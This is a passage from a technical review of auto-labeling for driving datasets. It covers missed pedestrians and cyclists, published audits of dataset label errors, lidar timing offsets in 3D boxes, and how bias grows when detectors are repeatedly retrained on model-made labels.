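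For missing objects, a less prominent result from the study is more useful. Qi and colleagues counted the boxes that overlapped a published box at least slightly:

| Distance | Human boxes | Auto-labeled boxes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 m | 11,543 | 11,360 | −1.6% |
| Beyond 50 m | 6,135 | 5,338 | −13.0% |
| All distances | 25,641 | 24,146 | −5.8% |

The human figures are presumably averages over the three sets of labels. If so, the auto-labeler found fewer vehicles than people did, and the gap was widest at long range. Beyond 50 meters, its boxes fit better than the human ones, with an average IoU of 76% compared with 73%. But Qi and colleagues caution that these averages cover different vehicles, and the auto-labeler may have missed the hardest ones.

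The auto-labels were still useful for training. A smaller detector trained on a tenth of the human-labeled recordings reached an AP of 64.3%. Adding auto-labels for the other nine-tenths raised this to 70.0%, close to the 71.2% it reached with human labels for everything. The auto-labeler had also been trained on only that tenth. In recordings from another town, mostly in the rain, auto-labels raised the smaller detector's AP from 59.4% to 64.2%. These gains were measured after one round of training, against published labels that the auto-labeler didn't make.

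### DetZero and its successors

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) designed *DetZero* to produce more complete tracks. Its tracker keeps a lost object's track open until the end of the recording. It also processes the recording in reverse and merges the forward and reverse results. Separate networks then refine each object's size, position and confidence score.

On the five recordings from Waymo's human study, DetZero reached an AP of 90.24% at an IoU of 0.7, compared with 86.45% for the people who relabeled them. At 0.8, the scores were 67.61% and 60.49%. Ma and colleagues say the relabelers worked from single scans, which would have put them at a disadvantage. But Qi and colleagues counted one label per tracked object, which suggests that the relabelers followed objects through the recording.

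LabelFormer (2023) has the same basic design and concentrates on refining an object's trajectory. Xie and colleagues group it with DetZero and CTRL, another system from 2023. According to *A Differentiable Optimization Framework for Registering Sequential Bounding Boxes with Point Cloud* (2026), CTRL also surpassed human accuracy on Waymo's data. As in the title of the CTRL paper, *Once Detected, Never Lost*, the strength of these systems is keeping track of an object, but they must detect it first.

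Ma and colleagues also tested whether DetZero followed objects through whole recordings. They counted a track as found only if a single predicted track matched at least 80% of its boxes. DetZero found 57.8% of vehicle tracks and 51.6% of pedestrian tracks. It didn't necessarily miss the other objects, since a track also fails if its boxes are misplaced or if the tracker splits it in two. Still, these results are much less impressive than an AP of almost 90%.

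Ma and colleagues found fewer pedestrians in the auto-labels than in the human labels, especially far away. Yet a detector trained on auto-labels for 90% of the recordings reached an AP of 78.6% for pedestrians, compared with 77.5% for one trained on human labels for all of them. They attribute the higher AP to fewer false alarms. Labels that omit distant pedestrians can therefore improve a detector's AP, at least when the omissions also remove examples too faint to learn from.

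The accuracy measurements of 2025 and 2026 mostly come from other sensors and places, so they don't show whether the technology has improved since DetZero. On the 749 human-labeled frames, Xie and colleagues' vehicle labels reached a tracking accuracy of 76.7%, so misses, false alarms and identity switches together equaled 23.3% of the number of human-labeled boxes. On lidar recordings from a bicycle, the results were good for vehicles and much worse for people.

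### Cyclists discarded during refinement

MS3D++ is an auto-labeling framework for data unlike what existing detectors were trained on. It merges the boxes of several detectors trained on other datasets, then refines the result over time. Xie and colleagues adapted it for their vehicle labels. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* notes that the basic version discards cyclists during refinement, so the finished labels contain none even if the detectors find every cyclist.

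This blind spot comes from a design choice, so better detectors wouldn't remove it. The bicycle team used VRU-Label3D, a modified version that keeps cyclists (VRU stands for vulnerable road user). The table shows the AP of its labels and the range for four detectors, before and after training on those labels:

| | Vehicles | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-labels | 79.6% | 51.7% | 60.2% |
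| Detectors before training | 68.5–79.3% | 27.9–51.8% | 47.0–59.5% |
| Detectors after training | 80.7–83.8% | 59.7–70.5% | 73.5–77.7% |

The main weakness of the auto-labels was low recall, especially for cyclists, but the detectors learned enough from the labeled cyclists to find others that the labels had missed. This supports the milder assumptions in the probability model. It doesn't show what happens when a whole class has no labels, because the detectors would have nothing similar to learn from. AP may also favor the detectors somewhat, since they can list many uncertain boxes that the auto-labeler has already filtered out.

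The test set is small, with 365 cyclist boxes from three recordings. It is also not fully independent, because the annotator made it by correcting the auto-labels using camera images, so it may omit some of the cyclists that the auto-labels missed.

The team didn't score the unmodified MS3D++, but we can estimate the effect of its design. If its labels were equally good for vehicles and pedestrians but had no cyclists, their mAP would fall from 63.9% to 43.8%. That drop appears only if the test labels include cyclists. If the same software made the test labels, mAP would be averaged over only the other two classes, and missing every cyclist would raise the score from 63.9% to 65.7%.

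### Cheap labels and precise labels

Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection*, studied a simpler method for ordinary images. They gave a general detector a list of class names, kept every box above a chosen confidence cutoff and trained a small detector on the result. All four work at Voxel51, which makes FiftyOne, software for managing image datasets and their labels, so the company may benefit from findings that favor auto-labeling.

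Auto-labeling four datasets cost $1.18, the price of renting a graphics processor for 1.27 hours. Human labels would have cost an estimated $124,092, based on 3.4 million boxes at an annotation service's price of 3.6 cents each. Neither figure includes the human-labeled test images or the work of finding a good cutoff, which Griffin and colleagues did by comparing many settings against human labels.

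The savings came with a small loss of accuracy on everyday photographs and a large one on driving images. With labels from the general detector YOLO-World, the small detector reached an mAP of 71.5% on PASCAL VOC, compared with 75.6% with human labels. On the driving dataset BDD, it reached 27.1%, compared with 43.4% with human labels.

A cautious team might choose a high cutoff so that almost every label is right. Griffin and colleagues found that this trained the worst detectors:

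| Dataset and cutoff | Precision of labels | Recall of labels | mAP of the trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, 0.2 | 60% | 89.3% | 71.5% |
| PASCAL VOC, 0.5 | 79% | 78.5% | 68.1% |
| PASCAL VOC, 0.8 | 94% | 55.8% | 61.2% |
| BDD, 0.2 | 80% | 25.1% | 27.1% |
| BDD, 0.5 | 91% | 10.5% | 25.9% |
| BDD, 0.8 | 95% | 1.5% | 24.7% |

In all 11 combinations of labeling model and dataset, the highest of these three cutoffs gave the most precise labels and the worst detector. Recall was the best single predictor of the detector's performance. This fits the earlier explanation that training treats unlabeled objects as background. But a high cutoff also leaves fewer examples to learn from, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

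On BDD, 98.5% of the objects had no correct label at the highest cutoff, yet mAP was only 2.4 points lower than at the lowest cutoff. As in Wu and colleagues' experiment with deleted labels, training may have lowered the detector's scores without changing their order much, which has little effect on mAP.

The results for "rider", the BDD class for people on bicycles and motorcycles, are the clearest sign of a blind spot. Detectors trained on human labels reached an AP of 31.3% for riders. Those trained on labels from two of the three labeling models scored 0.0% at every cutoff, and the best result with the third was 4.4%. The one-word prompt may have kept almost every rider out of the training labels. Griffin and colleagues suspect that "rider" is too ambiguous and suggest more descriptive class names.

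The auto-labelers also found objects that people had missed, such as a person behind a desk. In one daytime driving scene, the YOLO-World labels were more accurate than the human labels. A team that uses both could learn from the differences, including the problem with the riders, which auto-labels alone would not reveal.

### What average precision hides about rare objects

A labeling model's AP can't exceed the share of objects it ever finds. In the example with 10,000 pedestrians, the model missed 180 of the 300 hard ones, which lowers this ceiling by 1.8 points. It could score almost 98% while missing most of the people who step out from behind vans. Better-placed boxes could raise AP by a few points, which would more than offset the loss.

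AP also treats each box separately, so it doesn't show whether the missed boxes belong to the same person. Suppose 100 pedestrians are each visible in 200 scans. One auto-labeler misses each pedestrian in 20 scans, and another misses ten pedestrians in all 200. Both miss 2,000 of the 20,000 boxes and could have the same AP. Software can fill most of the gaps in the first set of labels, but the second set has no labels at all for ten people.

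Some tests exclude the hardest objects. Waymo's easier test level, which Qi and colleagues used for the human comparison, counts only objects with more than five lidar points. The harder level adds objects with one to five points, which can easily include a distant, mostly hidden pedestrian. DetZero's AP for pedestrians on the validation recordings was 89.5% at the easier level and 83.5% at the harder one.

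A set of labels also has a fixed score cutoff, while AP summarizes results over a range of cutoffs. Qi and colleagues, for example, kept only boxes with a score above 0.1 when they trained the smaller detector. A correct box with a low score can therefore add to an auto-labeler's AP and still be missing from the finished labels. None of these papers seems to report the share of real pedestrians missing from those labels, which is required for the probability model.

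### Auto-labels in tests

Most of these experiments train on auto-labels but test on labels that people made or checked. Developers have published far less about using auto-labels to test. Qi and colleagues write that auto-labels could help build datasets to train or evaluate later stages of the driving software, such as the one that predicts how road users will move. They don't report whether Waymo does this or how it would check the labels. *MotionSync* (2026) lists auto-labeling, benchmark preparation and reference data for simulation among the jobs that run on complete recordings.

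A pedestrian missing from the labels can be even harder to notice in a test of motion prediction than in a test of detection. Prediction software forecasts where each track it receives will go, so a pedestrian without a track produces neither a forecast to score nor a false alarm to investigate. The same risk applies to public motion datasets built from machine-made tracks.

Xie and colleagues transferred their lidar auto-labels to radar images, then used them both to train radar detectors and to test them. The test set had 458,376 boxes, and the better detector reached an mAP of about 81% at an IoU of 0.5. They mainly wanted to know whether correcting the radar images for the car's own motion improves detection. Missing labels affect that comparison less than they affect the mAP itself, because the detectors had the same labels with and without the correction.

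The missing labels matter more when a car relies on radar as a backup for lidar. Radar can detect some vehicles that lidar misses because of dust, bad weather or an obstacle in the way. Those vehicles have no lidar label, so both training and testing penalize the radar detector for finding them. Such training would weaken the radar detector in the situations where the backup matters most. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that lidar labels limit what a radar detector can learn beyond lidar, and they plan to add hand-made radar labels for scenes in which the lidar has a poor view. *Drones as Annotators* (2026) uses aerial images to help label lidar data.

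## Audits of published datasets

Counting the objects missing from a dataset's labels requires searching the images more thoroughly than the original annotators did. Penquitt and colleagues, who also showed how seeing a proposed class sways annotators' votes, did this for KITTI, Cityscapes, PASCAL VOC and part of COCO, paying for 5,000 hours of annotation.

### A search in stages

The team split the work into small tasks:

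1. An annotator looks through an image for a single class, such as cyclists, and puts a point on each one, including doubtful ones. A second and a third annotator see these points and add any that are missing.
2. An annotator draws a box around the object at each point, and another checks and corrects it.
3. At least 11 people choose the object's class or answer that they can't tell.
4. Experts merge duplicate boxes, and annotators vote again on ambiguous objects.

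Experts also looked through many of the images after the second stage and added objects that the annotators had missed.

This is slow because the annotators search for each class separately. On COCO, looking for one class in one image took 2.5 seconds on average. With 80 classes and three annotators, the search takes ten minutes of work per image before anyone draws a box. Searching COCO's 118,000 training images would have taken almost 20,000 hours, so the team relabeled only the 5,000 validation images.

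To measure the result, three experts examined 600 images from each dataset (500 from Cityscapes) and counted the visible objects that were missing from the original labels and from the new ones:

| Dataset | Visible objects in the sample | Missing from original labels | Missing from new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 5,908 | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| PASCAL VOC | 2,072 | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| COCO | 4,666 | 13.1% | 6.1% |
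| Cityscapes | 11,594 | 11.1% | 3.8% |

The new labels are much more complete, but the procedure still missed objects that the original annotators had found. The team reviewed 5,435 boxes that appeared only in the original labels and judged that 3,894 belonged in the dataset. Adding these boxes lowered COCO's missing share from 6.1% to 3.6%.

The COCO figures are hard to reconcile. If the share of objects without labels fell from 13.1% to 6.1%, the number of labels should have risen by about 8%, but it rose by 40%. The experts also counted 7.8 visible objects per image, while the new labels contain 10.3. COCO's crowd labels, which put one box around a whole group of people, may explain this. The experts may have counted everyone inside as labeled, whereas the new labels give each person a box. COCO's true share of unlabeled objects could therefore be well above 13.1%.

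### The regions KITTI ignores

KITTI's figure is the highest, mainly because its makers marked some regions "don't care" and left the objects there unlabeled. The new labels cover these regions, and the experts counted every visible object in them. The number of missing boxes therefore depends heavily on what counts as an error:

| Objects counted as missing from KITTI | Whole image | Outside the ignored regions |
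|---|---|---|
| Any height, at least half the votes for the class | 22,710 | 6,650 |
| At least 25 pixels tall, at least half the votes | 4,530 | 1,865 |
| At least 40 pixels tall, at least 80% of the votes | 961 | 397 |

The original labels contain 39,597 boxes. With 6,650 boxes missing outside the ignored regions, the missing share appears to be roughly 14%, close to that of the other datasets. The 397 missing boxes that are large and clear equal only 1% of the original number.

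A benchmark can reasonably ignore regions that are too difficult to label, but a vehicle still has to detect pedestrians there, and the benchmark score doesn't measure whether it would.

### Small objects and overlapping objects

Penquitt and colleagues conclude that missing boxes are the main type of label error in all four datasets, which is true when they count objects of every size. When they count only clear objects at least 40 pixels tall, misplaced boxes outnumber missing ones in every dataset except Cityscapes. On COCO, for example, they find 3,497 misplaced boxes and 2,685 missing ones. Wrong classes are rare in both counts.

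However, some of the boxes counted as misplaced are actually missing objects in crowded places. The team counted an object as missing only if its new box had an IoU of 0.1 or less with every original box. If the IoU was between 0.1 and 0.5 and the object had no better match, the team counted a misplaced box. Suppose the two cyclists in the street image overlap, and the original labels include the front cyclist but not the rear one. The rear cyclist may then count as a misplaced box, although nobody labeled that person.

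The Cityscapes results also hint at anchoring. For the validation images, annotators started from scratch. For the training images, they saw the original boxes and only had to add what was missing, much like reviewers in pre-labeling. By our calculation from the team's counts, annotators found 12.2 missing objects per 100 original boxes when they started from scratch and 7.6 when they saw the existing boxes. Among large, clear objects, the figures were 4.7 and 3.3.

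Annotators who see existing boxes may search less thoroughly, as the experiments on reviewers suggest. But the team didn't assign images to the two procedures at random, and the validation images contain more objects on average, which makes omissions more likely. The existing boxes also came from people, not a detector. The comparison is still useful because the annotators were working on real omissions in driving images, while most experiments used planted errors.

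### Changes in scores and rankings

The team scored six detectors against the original labels and the new ones. On COCO and PASCAL VOC, all six scored lower against the new labels, by up to 7 points. On Cityscapes, all six scored higher, by 2 to 10 points, probably in part because the new labels exclude objects whose class was uncertain.

The rankings changed much less. On COCO and PASCAL VOC, only detectors next to each other in the ranking swapped places. This limits the practical harm to anyone who uses these benchmarks to choose a detector.

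Rankings were less stable on the two driving datasets. Grounding DINO, the general detector that takes a text prompt, rose from fourth to first on KITTI and from fourth to second on Cityscapes. The detectors it overtook on each dataset had all trained on that dataset's original labels. They may have learned to miss the objects those labels omitted, which would lower their scores once those objects had boxes.

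Omissions can't explain all of the loss, though, because on KITTI the three detectors trained on the original labels also lost 27 to 36 points on large objects, few of which were missing from those labels. Different rules about where a box should end, for example when a parked car hides part of another, may account for much of that loss.

A stable ranking is also little help in a safety argument, which depends on how many pedestrians the channels miss, separately and together.

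### Moving objects in the wrong place

A label can also fit the sensor data closely and still be wrong. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in two public datasets, Argoverse 2 and MAN TruckScenes, and in a private one.

A rotating lidar typically takes 100 milliseconds to complete a scan, so it hits different objects at different times. The dataset nevertheless assigns all boxes in a scan to a single reference time. An annotator who fits a box tightly around the points of a moving car places it where the car was when the laser hit it. The resulting error is

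speed × (time of the laser hit − reference time)

If the lidar scans a car traveling at 30 meters per second (108 km/h) 30 milliseconds after the reference time, the box is 0.9 meters too far ahead. If the recording vehicle carries several lidars, each may scan the car at a different moment, so the car appears in several slightly different positions and the annotator has to pick one.

Justo Miro and colleagues wrote software that adjusts the boxes along each object's whole path. For a candidate path, it estimates the object's speed, acceleration and rate of turn, then uses them to move every lidar point to where it would have been at the reference time. It looks for the path that best meets three criteria:

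- The object moves in a physically plausible way from one label to the next.
- The boxes contain as many of the moved points as possible, and these points lie close to the sides.
- When several positions fit about equally well, the box is farther from the recording vehicle, because lidar hits the near sides of an object.

The table shows how far the original boxes were from the corrected ones for objects moving at 3 meters per second or more. The spread is one standard deviation, which is a third of the value the team reports.

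| Dataset | Average speed | Spread along direction of travel | Spread to the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 | 11.1 m/s | 0.45 m | 0.18 m |
| MAN TruckScenes | 13.6 m/s | 0.85 m | 0.40 m |
| Private dataset | 15.6 m/s | 0.72 m | 0.23 m |

The largest errors were about 2.5 meters. For a car 4.5 meters long, a box 0.45 meters too far ahead has an IoU of 0.82 with the correct box, which is enough for most tests. At 1 meter the IoU falls to 0.64, below the usual threshold of 0.7 for vehicles in the Waymo dataset, and at 2.5 meters it is 0.29.

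The team measured the improvement by counting the motion-corrected points inside the boxes, and the count rose by 18% to 30%. This is weak evidence that the new positions are right, because the software positioned the boxes partly to include as many points as possible. Nobody independently measured where the cars had been.

The direction of the errors is more convincing. In Argoverse 2, each scan runs from the reference time to 100 milliseconds later, so boxes fitted to the points should be too far ahead. In the other two datasets, the reference time is in the middle of the scan, and the lidar covers the side with most of the traffic before then, so the boxes should be too far behind. The errors tend to be in the expected direction in all three datasets. They also increase with speed but not with distance from the recording vehicle.

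The sizes may not be typical. The team corrected only ten sequences per dataset because the software is slow, and chose the ten with the fastest traffic for Argoverse 2.

### The effect on a benchmark

To estimate the effect on scores, Justo Miro and colleagues added random errors to the Argoverse 2 validation labels, matching the size of the errors they had measured. When they scored an existing detector, VoxelNeXt, against the altered labels, its AP fell from 30.5% to 26.0%. This 4.5-point drop is larger than the 2.3-point margin by which VoxelNeXt had passed the previous leader, FSD, to take first place on this benchmark.

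This shows that the benchmark is sensitive to errors of this size, but not that VoxelNeXt's lead is wrong. The team didn't score FSD against the altered labels, and FSD's AP would probably have fallen too. The experiment also added random errors to the labels instead of correcting the real ones. Because the real errors mostly point in one direction, a detector trained on them can learn to place its boxes too far ahead and match the test labels, while a detector that places boxes correctly loses points.

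The shift can also give redundant channels the same error. A camera detector and a lidar detector trained on the same boxes may both place a car half a meter ahead of its real position, and neither the test nor a comparison between the channels would reveal the error.

### Tracks as reference labels

Shifted boxes can do more damage in datasets for motion prediction, where an object's later positions are the correct answer. Speed is calculated from the difference between successive positions, so a shift affects it only if the shift changes from one label to the next. At ten labels per second, a change of half a meter between labels makes the calculated speed wrong by 5 meters per second. Smoothing the path reduces such jumps, but it can also hide real braking.

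An auto-labeler that fits boxes to lidar points can make the same mistake unless it accounts for when each point was recorded. If its tracks are used as the reference, its errors become part of the ground truth for the prediction software. People can find pedestrians missing from the tracks by searching the recordings, but they can't judge a moving car's position to within 10 centimeters by eye.

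A second measurement could settle that question. For example, a test car with a precise satellite receiver could record its own path while driving past the lidar vehicle. Comparing the recorded path with the track would reveal errors in position and speed, but only for road users that carry a receiver.

The correction by Justo Miro and colleagues needs no extra equipment, but it relies on the same lidar points and starts from existing tracks, so it can move a box but can't add a pedestrian who has no track. It also requires the time of each lidar point. Most of the public datasets they considered don't provide this in enough detail, which makes the errors in those datasets hard even to diagnose.

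### Models that look for label errors

Because a complete second search is expensive, researchers have developed methods that use a model to find likely errors. A detector processes the labeled images, and software ranks the detections that don't match a label by how suspicious they are. People then check the most suspicious ones. Checking false alarms by eye works the same way, but without the ranking.

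The simplest ranking uses the detector's confidence. MetaDetect trains a second model to predict whether each detection is correct. Loss inspection ranks boxes by their training loss, which is high for a confidently detected object without a label. ObjectLab calculates separate scores for overlooked objects, misplaced boxes and wrong classes.

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, tested these methods on the pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images. To find as many people as possible, they used two procedures, each with three annotators. In one, annotators drew boxes directly and produced 2,833. In the other, they marked points first and produced 2,099. Combining the two sets of boxes and removing duplicates left 3,078, so neither procedure had found everyone. Other annotators then decided which boxes contained pedestrians rather than cyclists or people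 sitting down.

The original labels included 896 pedestrians. The team found between 206 and 862 pedestrians with a missing or badly misplaced box, depending on the counting rules. The lower figure counts only clear cases at least 25 pixels tall and outside the ignored regions.

For the main comparison, the team kept the limits on height and clarity but included the ignored regions, which gave 330 errors. The detector Cascade R-CNN had boxes for 260 of them, missing 21%, and YOLOX had boxes for 186, missing 44%. Under the looser rules, even the best methods missed up to 66% of the errors.

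Penquitt and colleagues attribute most of these misses to the detectors rather than the rankings, which can only order pedestrians that a detector has already boxed. The detectors rarely found small pedestrians because their training data contained few of them. That data presumably came from the rest of KITTI and had the same gaps in its labels, and a detector trained on incomplete labels is poorly suited to finding the missing ones.

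If a team checked a dataset with the same model and settings that had labeled it, the list of suspected errors would contain none of the objects that the model had missed. A short list can therefore mean either that the labels are good or that the checking model misses the same objects as the labeling model.

### A checker with different training

A checking model with other training data should do better, and the 2026 re-annotation provides a test. Penquitt and colleagues used Grounding DINO as the detector and the differences between the original and new labels as the errors to find. Ranking by confidence worked best on all four datasets. The table shows the results at the cutoff that best balanced the two measures:

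| Dataset | Share of flagged boxes that were real errors | Share of errors found |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 57% | 62% |
| PASCAL VOC | 37% | 54% |
| COCO | 38% | 51% |
| Cityscapes | 28% | 44% |

Even with broad training, the checker missed 38% to 56% of the errors. The more elaborate methods found fewer errors than the checker did, although loss inspection had to use a different detector. On KITTI, for example, ObjectLab found 34% of the errors and MetaDetect found 16%.

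Without a cutoff, Grounding DINO's boxes overlapped with 98% to 100% of the errors in each dataset, but only 0.4% to 2.1% of the boxes pointed to a real error. On KITTI there were more than 200 boxes per image, so a reviewer who had to check them all might as well search the whole image. An IoU of 0.1 was enough to count as a find, so some of the matches were probably accidental. Overlapping with nearly all the errors in this way is weak evidence that the checker has no blind spots.

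Earlier studies had mostly tested such methods on artificial errors, and the methods did well on them. Artificial errors are probably easier to find than real ones, because the objects left unlabeled in real datasets tend to be small or partly hidden.

After an error is found, someone still has to decide what the correct label is. In the pedestrian study, the fastest way was to ask 11 people whether a box contained a pedestrian, which took 38 seconds per box in total. This introduced several hundred new errors, and the team concluded that low-quality corrections did more harm than good. The full procedure, with an average of 48 answers, took 125 seconds per box.

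The methods are still useful. In the pedestrian study, most of them found 150 to 200 errors in about the same time as the fastest manual search, or less. The lists they produce are a good source of errors to fix, but the length of a list is a poor estimate of how many errors remain.

### Human and model causes

A missing label doesn't show that a model caused the omission. KITTI's original labels came from people, and Penquitt and colleagues describe COCO's gaps as typical of human annotators, who may label only a few of the apples in a bowl or draw one box around a whole shelf of books. Justo Miro and colleagues suspect that whoever made the 3D boxes fitted them to an arbitrary set of lidar points, which either a person or a program could have done.

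The effect on redundant channels is the same in either case, so using people instead of a labeling model doesn't remove the common cause.

The audits also give a more realistic standard for judging model assistance. Suppose that unaided annotators leave out 11% of objects, the share missing from the original Cityscapes labels, and that reviewers add half of the objects a labeling model misses. By the earlier formula, reviewed labels are less complete than unaided ones only if the model misses more than 22% of objects. This threshold is probably somewhat too high, because the original annotators left out some objects on purpose, such as individual bicycles in a dense group.

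An auditor also can't tell from the kinds of objects missing whether a person or a model missed them, because people and models seem to overlook many of the same objects. The new KITTI labels include 1,030 sitting people, compared with 222 in the original ones, though some of the increase comes from the ignored regions. Qi and colleagues named sitting pedestrians among the objects that Waymo's auto-labeler missed.

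The labeling workflow can provide better evidence of whether a model caused the errors. In Open Images, for example, no classifier had suggested most of the missing classes, so those omissions can be traced fairly directly to the models. For other datasets, an auditor would need the model's original proposals, the finished labels, and labels that people made for a sample of the same images without seeing any proposals. The auditor could then check whether the finished labels omit more of the objects that the model missed than the unaided labels do.

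## Theory and simulation of repeated retraining on model-made labels

An audit examines one finished dataset, but a detector trained on that dataset often labels the next one. Its misses leave gaps in the new labels, which affect the next detector trained on them. The example with 10,000 pedestrians covered only one round of this. Over many rounds, the gaps could grow, level off or shrink.

### A recursion for one hard kind of object

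Take one hard kind of object, such as pedestrians stepping out from behind vans, and let u be the share of them that have no label in the current training data. Suppose the next model finds a share a(1 − u) of them, where a is the share it would find if all of them had labels. Reviewers add a share c of the ones it misses. The unlabeled share in the next round is then

u′ = (1 − a(1 − u))(1 − c)

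Suppose a team starts with complete labels and a is 0.9. The first model misses 10% of the hard pedestrians. If reviewers add half of those, 5% stay unlabeled. The second model learns from the other 95%, so it finds 0.9 × 95% = 85.5%, and 7.25% stay unlabeled after review. The increase gets smaller each round, and the unlabeled share settles at

(1 − a)(1 − c) / (1 − a(1 − c))

| Share of misses that reviewers add | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Settles at |
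|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 7% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 10% | 9% | 16% | 31% | 42% | 47% |
| None | 10% | 19% | 41% | 65% | 100% |

Reviewers who label half of the hard pedestrians the model misses keep the problem small, because they also catch half of the misses caused by gaps in earlier labels. Reviewers who label only a tenth of the misses eventually leave almost half of the hard pedestrians unlabeled. After one round, though, they leave only four percentage points more unlabeled than the better reviewers do, so an early check could miss the difference. Without reviewers, each model finds 90% of the hard pedestrians in the previous labels, and labels for hard pedestrians gradually disappear from the data.

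The starting point affects only how long this takes. If no hard pedestrians are labeled at first and reviewers add half of the misses each round, the unlabeled share falls to 50%, then 27.5%, and eventually 9%. Similarly, starting with a perfect hand-labeled dataset delays the decline but doesn't prevent it.

The pathologists in the cell experiment restored 18% of the deleted cells that were hardest to spot. With c at 0.18, the unlabeled share settles at 31%. A better model also lowers this share. If a is 0.99, it settles at 8% even when reviewers add only a tenth of the misses.

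### Detectors that find more than their labels contain

The recursion assumes, as a simplification, that a model's detection rate falls in proportion to the missing labels. Without reviewers, this assumption determines the outcome, because each model finds fewer objects than its training labels contained and so produces a less complete set of labels for the next model.

A real detector may find a larger share of the hard pedestrians than its training labels cover. Suppose it finds 1.8 times the labeled share, up to 90%. If only 30% of the hard pedestrians have labels, the next detector finds 54% and the one after that 90%, with no help from reviewers. If none have labels, the detector still finds none. In practice, the outcome depends on whether the detections a team keeps as labels cover more of the hard objects than the previous labels did.

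In *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform*, all four detectors scored higher than the auto-labels they had learned from, even for cyclists. But the paper covers only one round of retraining, and the detectors weren't learning from their own output. They had already trained on the human-labeled nuScenes dataset, and the auto-labels combined the results of detectors trained on several datasets.

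In *Multimodal Urban Tree Detection from Satellite and Street-Level Imagery*, Kim and Moghimi (2026) trained a detector on hand-labeled photos of trees and ran it on new street images from Los Angeles. They added every box with a score above 0.8 to the training labels, retrained the detector, and repeated the process for ten rounds. Recall fell from 75% to 67%, and missed trees in the test images rose from 955 to 1,253 out of 3,791.

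Most of the newly labeled images had only one box, around an obvious tree, so training treated the other trees as background. Precision stayed between 83% and 87% and false alarms became less frequent, so a team that checked only whether the boxes were correct would not have noticed the missing boxes.

In another version, people reviewed the images in which the detector gave at least one box a score below 0.5, and recall rose to 87%. When Kim and Moghimi combined this review with the automatic labels, recall reached 88%, so the confident boxes no longer appeared to do any harm. Reviewers still never saw images in which the detector found no tree or scored every box 0.5 or higher.

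The decline without review was much slower than in the recursion, probably because the original hand-labeled images stayed in the training set. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the corrections, since the versions added different images.

### How a model becomes confident in its own errors

A pseudo-label is a model's prediction used as a training label. Suppose a classifier assigns a 55% probability to "dog" for a photo of a cat. If "dog" becomes the label, training raises that probability, perhaps to 80%. The next pseudo-label is again "dog", and the mistake is now harder to reverse. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) calls this confirmation bias.

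Arazo and colleagues use pseudo-labels that keep the full set of probabilities, but an extra term in the training loss pushes each prediction toward a single class. They found that the network's certainty in its wrong predictions increased sharply during training.

They tested two remedies on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photos in ten classes. One was to include at least 16 hand-labeled images in every batch of 100 that the network trained on. The other, called mixup, blends pairs of images and their labels, which discourages extreme confidence. The table shows the error rates:

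| Training method | 500 hand-labeled images | 4,000 hand-labeled images |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels without either remedy | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| At least 16 hand-labeled images per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

A network trained on the 500 hand-labeled images alone had an error rate of about 44% on a separate test set. Plain pseudo-labeling therefore seems to have been worse than ignoring the unlabeled images, while pseudo-labeling with both remedies was far better. The first remedy needs no additional labels, because the network trains on the same 500 images more often.

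In this experiment, the ten classes were equally common and the training loss penalized the network for neglecting any of them, which makes it hard for a class to disappear. Object detection lacks this safeguard because nobody knows, for example, how many pedestrians behind vans a set of recordings should contain. If the detector gives such a pedestrian a score of 0.4 and the cutoff is 0.5, the pedestrian is labeled as background in the next round, and training pushes the score down further.

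Greater confidence can also help. *DINOSTAR* (2025) describes a roadside lidar detector that first learns from labels made by simpler programs, then repeatedly retrains on its own labels. The stated aim is to increase the detector's "belief" in its predictions and so make it more resilient to the programs' errors. This is plausible when the errors are scattered, because the detector can learn what the correct labels have in common. But if all the programs miss the same kind of pedestrian, greater confidence makes that error worse.

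### When bias stays within a limit

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) derives a condition under which repeated retraining can't increase a bias without limit. Each round, the dataset grows by m examples labeled by people and k labeled by the current model, and a new model trains on everything collected so far. "Bias" here means the gap between the model's predictions and the human labels on some statistic, such as the share of images labeled "dog".

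The condition is that each model adds only a little bias of its own. Whatever labels it learns from, its predictions must differ from them on this statistic by no more than δ on average, and δ must not increase as the dataset grows. The total bias then never exceeds

δ(m + k)/m

A simplified calculation shows where this limit comes from. Let B be the model's bias after many rounds, and assume the human labels are unbiased. The training data then have a bias of B × k/(m + k), and the model adds at most δ. Setting B equal to their sum and solving for B gives the formula. The limit is 2δ if people label half of the new examples and 5δ if they label a fifth. If they label none, there is no limit.

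A model meets the condition more easily if its predictions reproduce the proportions in its training data. Suppose a set of photos shows twice as many nurses as doctors, and nothing in the photos distinguishes the two. A model that always gives the most likely answer labels everyone a nurse, so the "doctor" label disappears in one round. If it instead answers "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time and "doctor" otherwise, it preserves the proportions but mislabels many individual photos.

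An auto-labeler with a fixed cutoff works like the first model. If 40% of the faint shapes at the edge of the road are pedestrians and every shape scores 0.4, a cutoff of 0.5 discards them all, including the pedestrians. Labeling a random 40% of the shapes as pedestrians would keep the pedestrian count about right, but most of the boxes would be around other things.

Taori and Hashimoto tested the theory on several tasks. One used images similar to CIFAR-10, half of them dogs. Over 90 rounds, the share of "dog" predictions rose by only 0.8 percentage points when the model labeled 80% of the new images, and by 0.3 points when it labeled half.

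The result was very different for photos of activities such as cooking, where the model also had to label the person as male or female. For activities in which about 70% of the labels were female, the first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, this rose to 97% when most labels were model-made and 95% when half were. Most of the bias therefore appeared before any feedback. With a δ of about 20 points, the formula allows the share to reach 100% in both cases, so it sets no limit on the bias.

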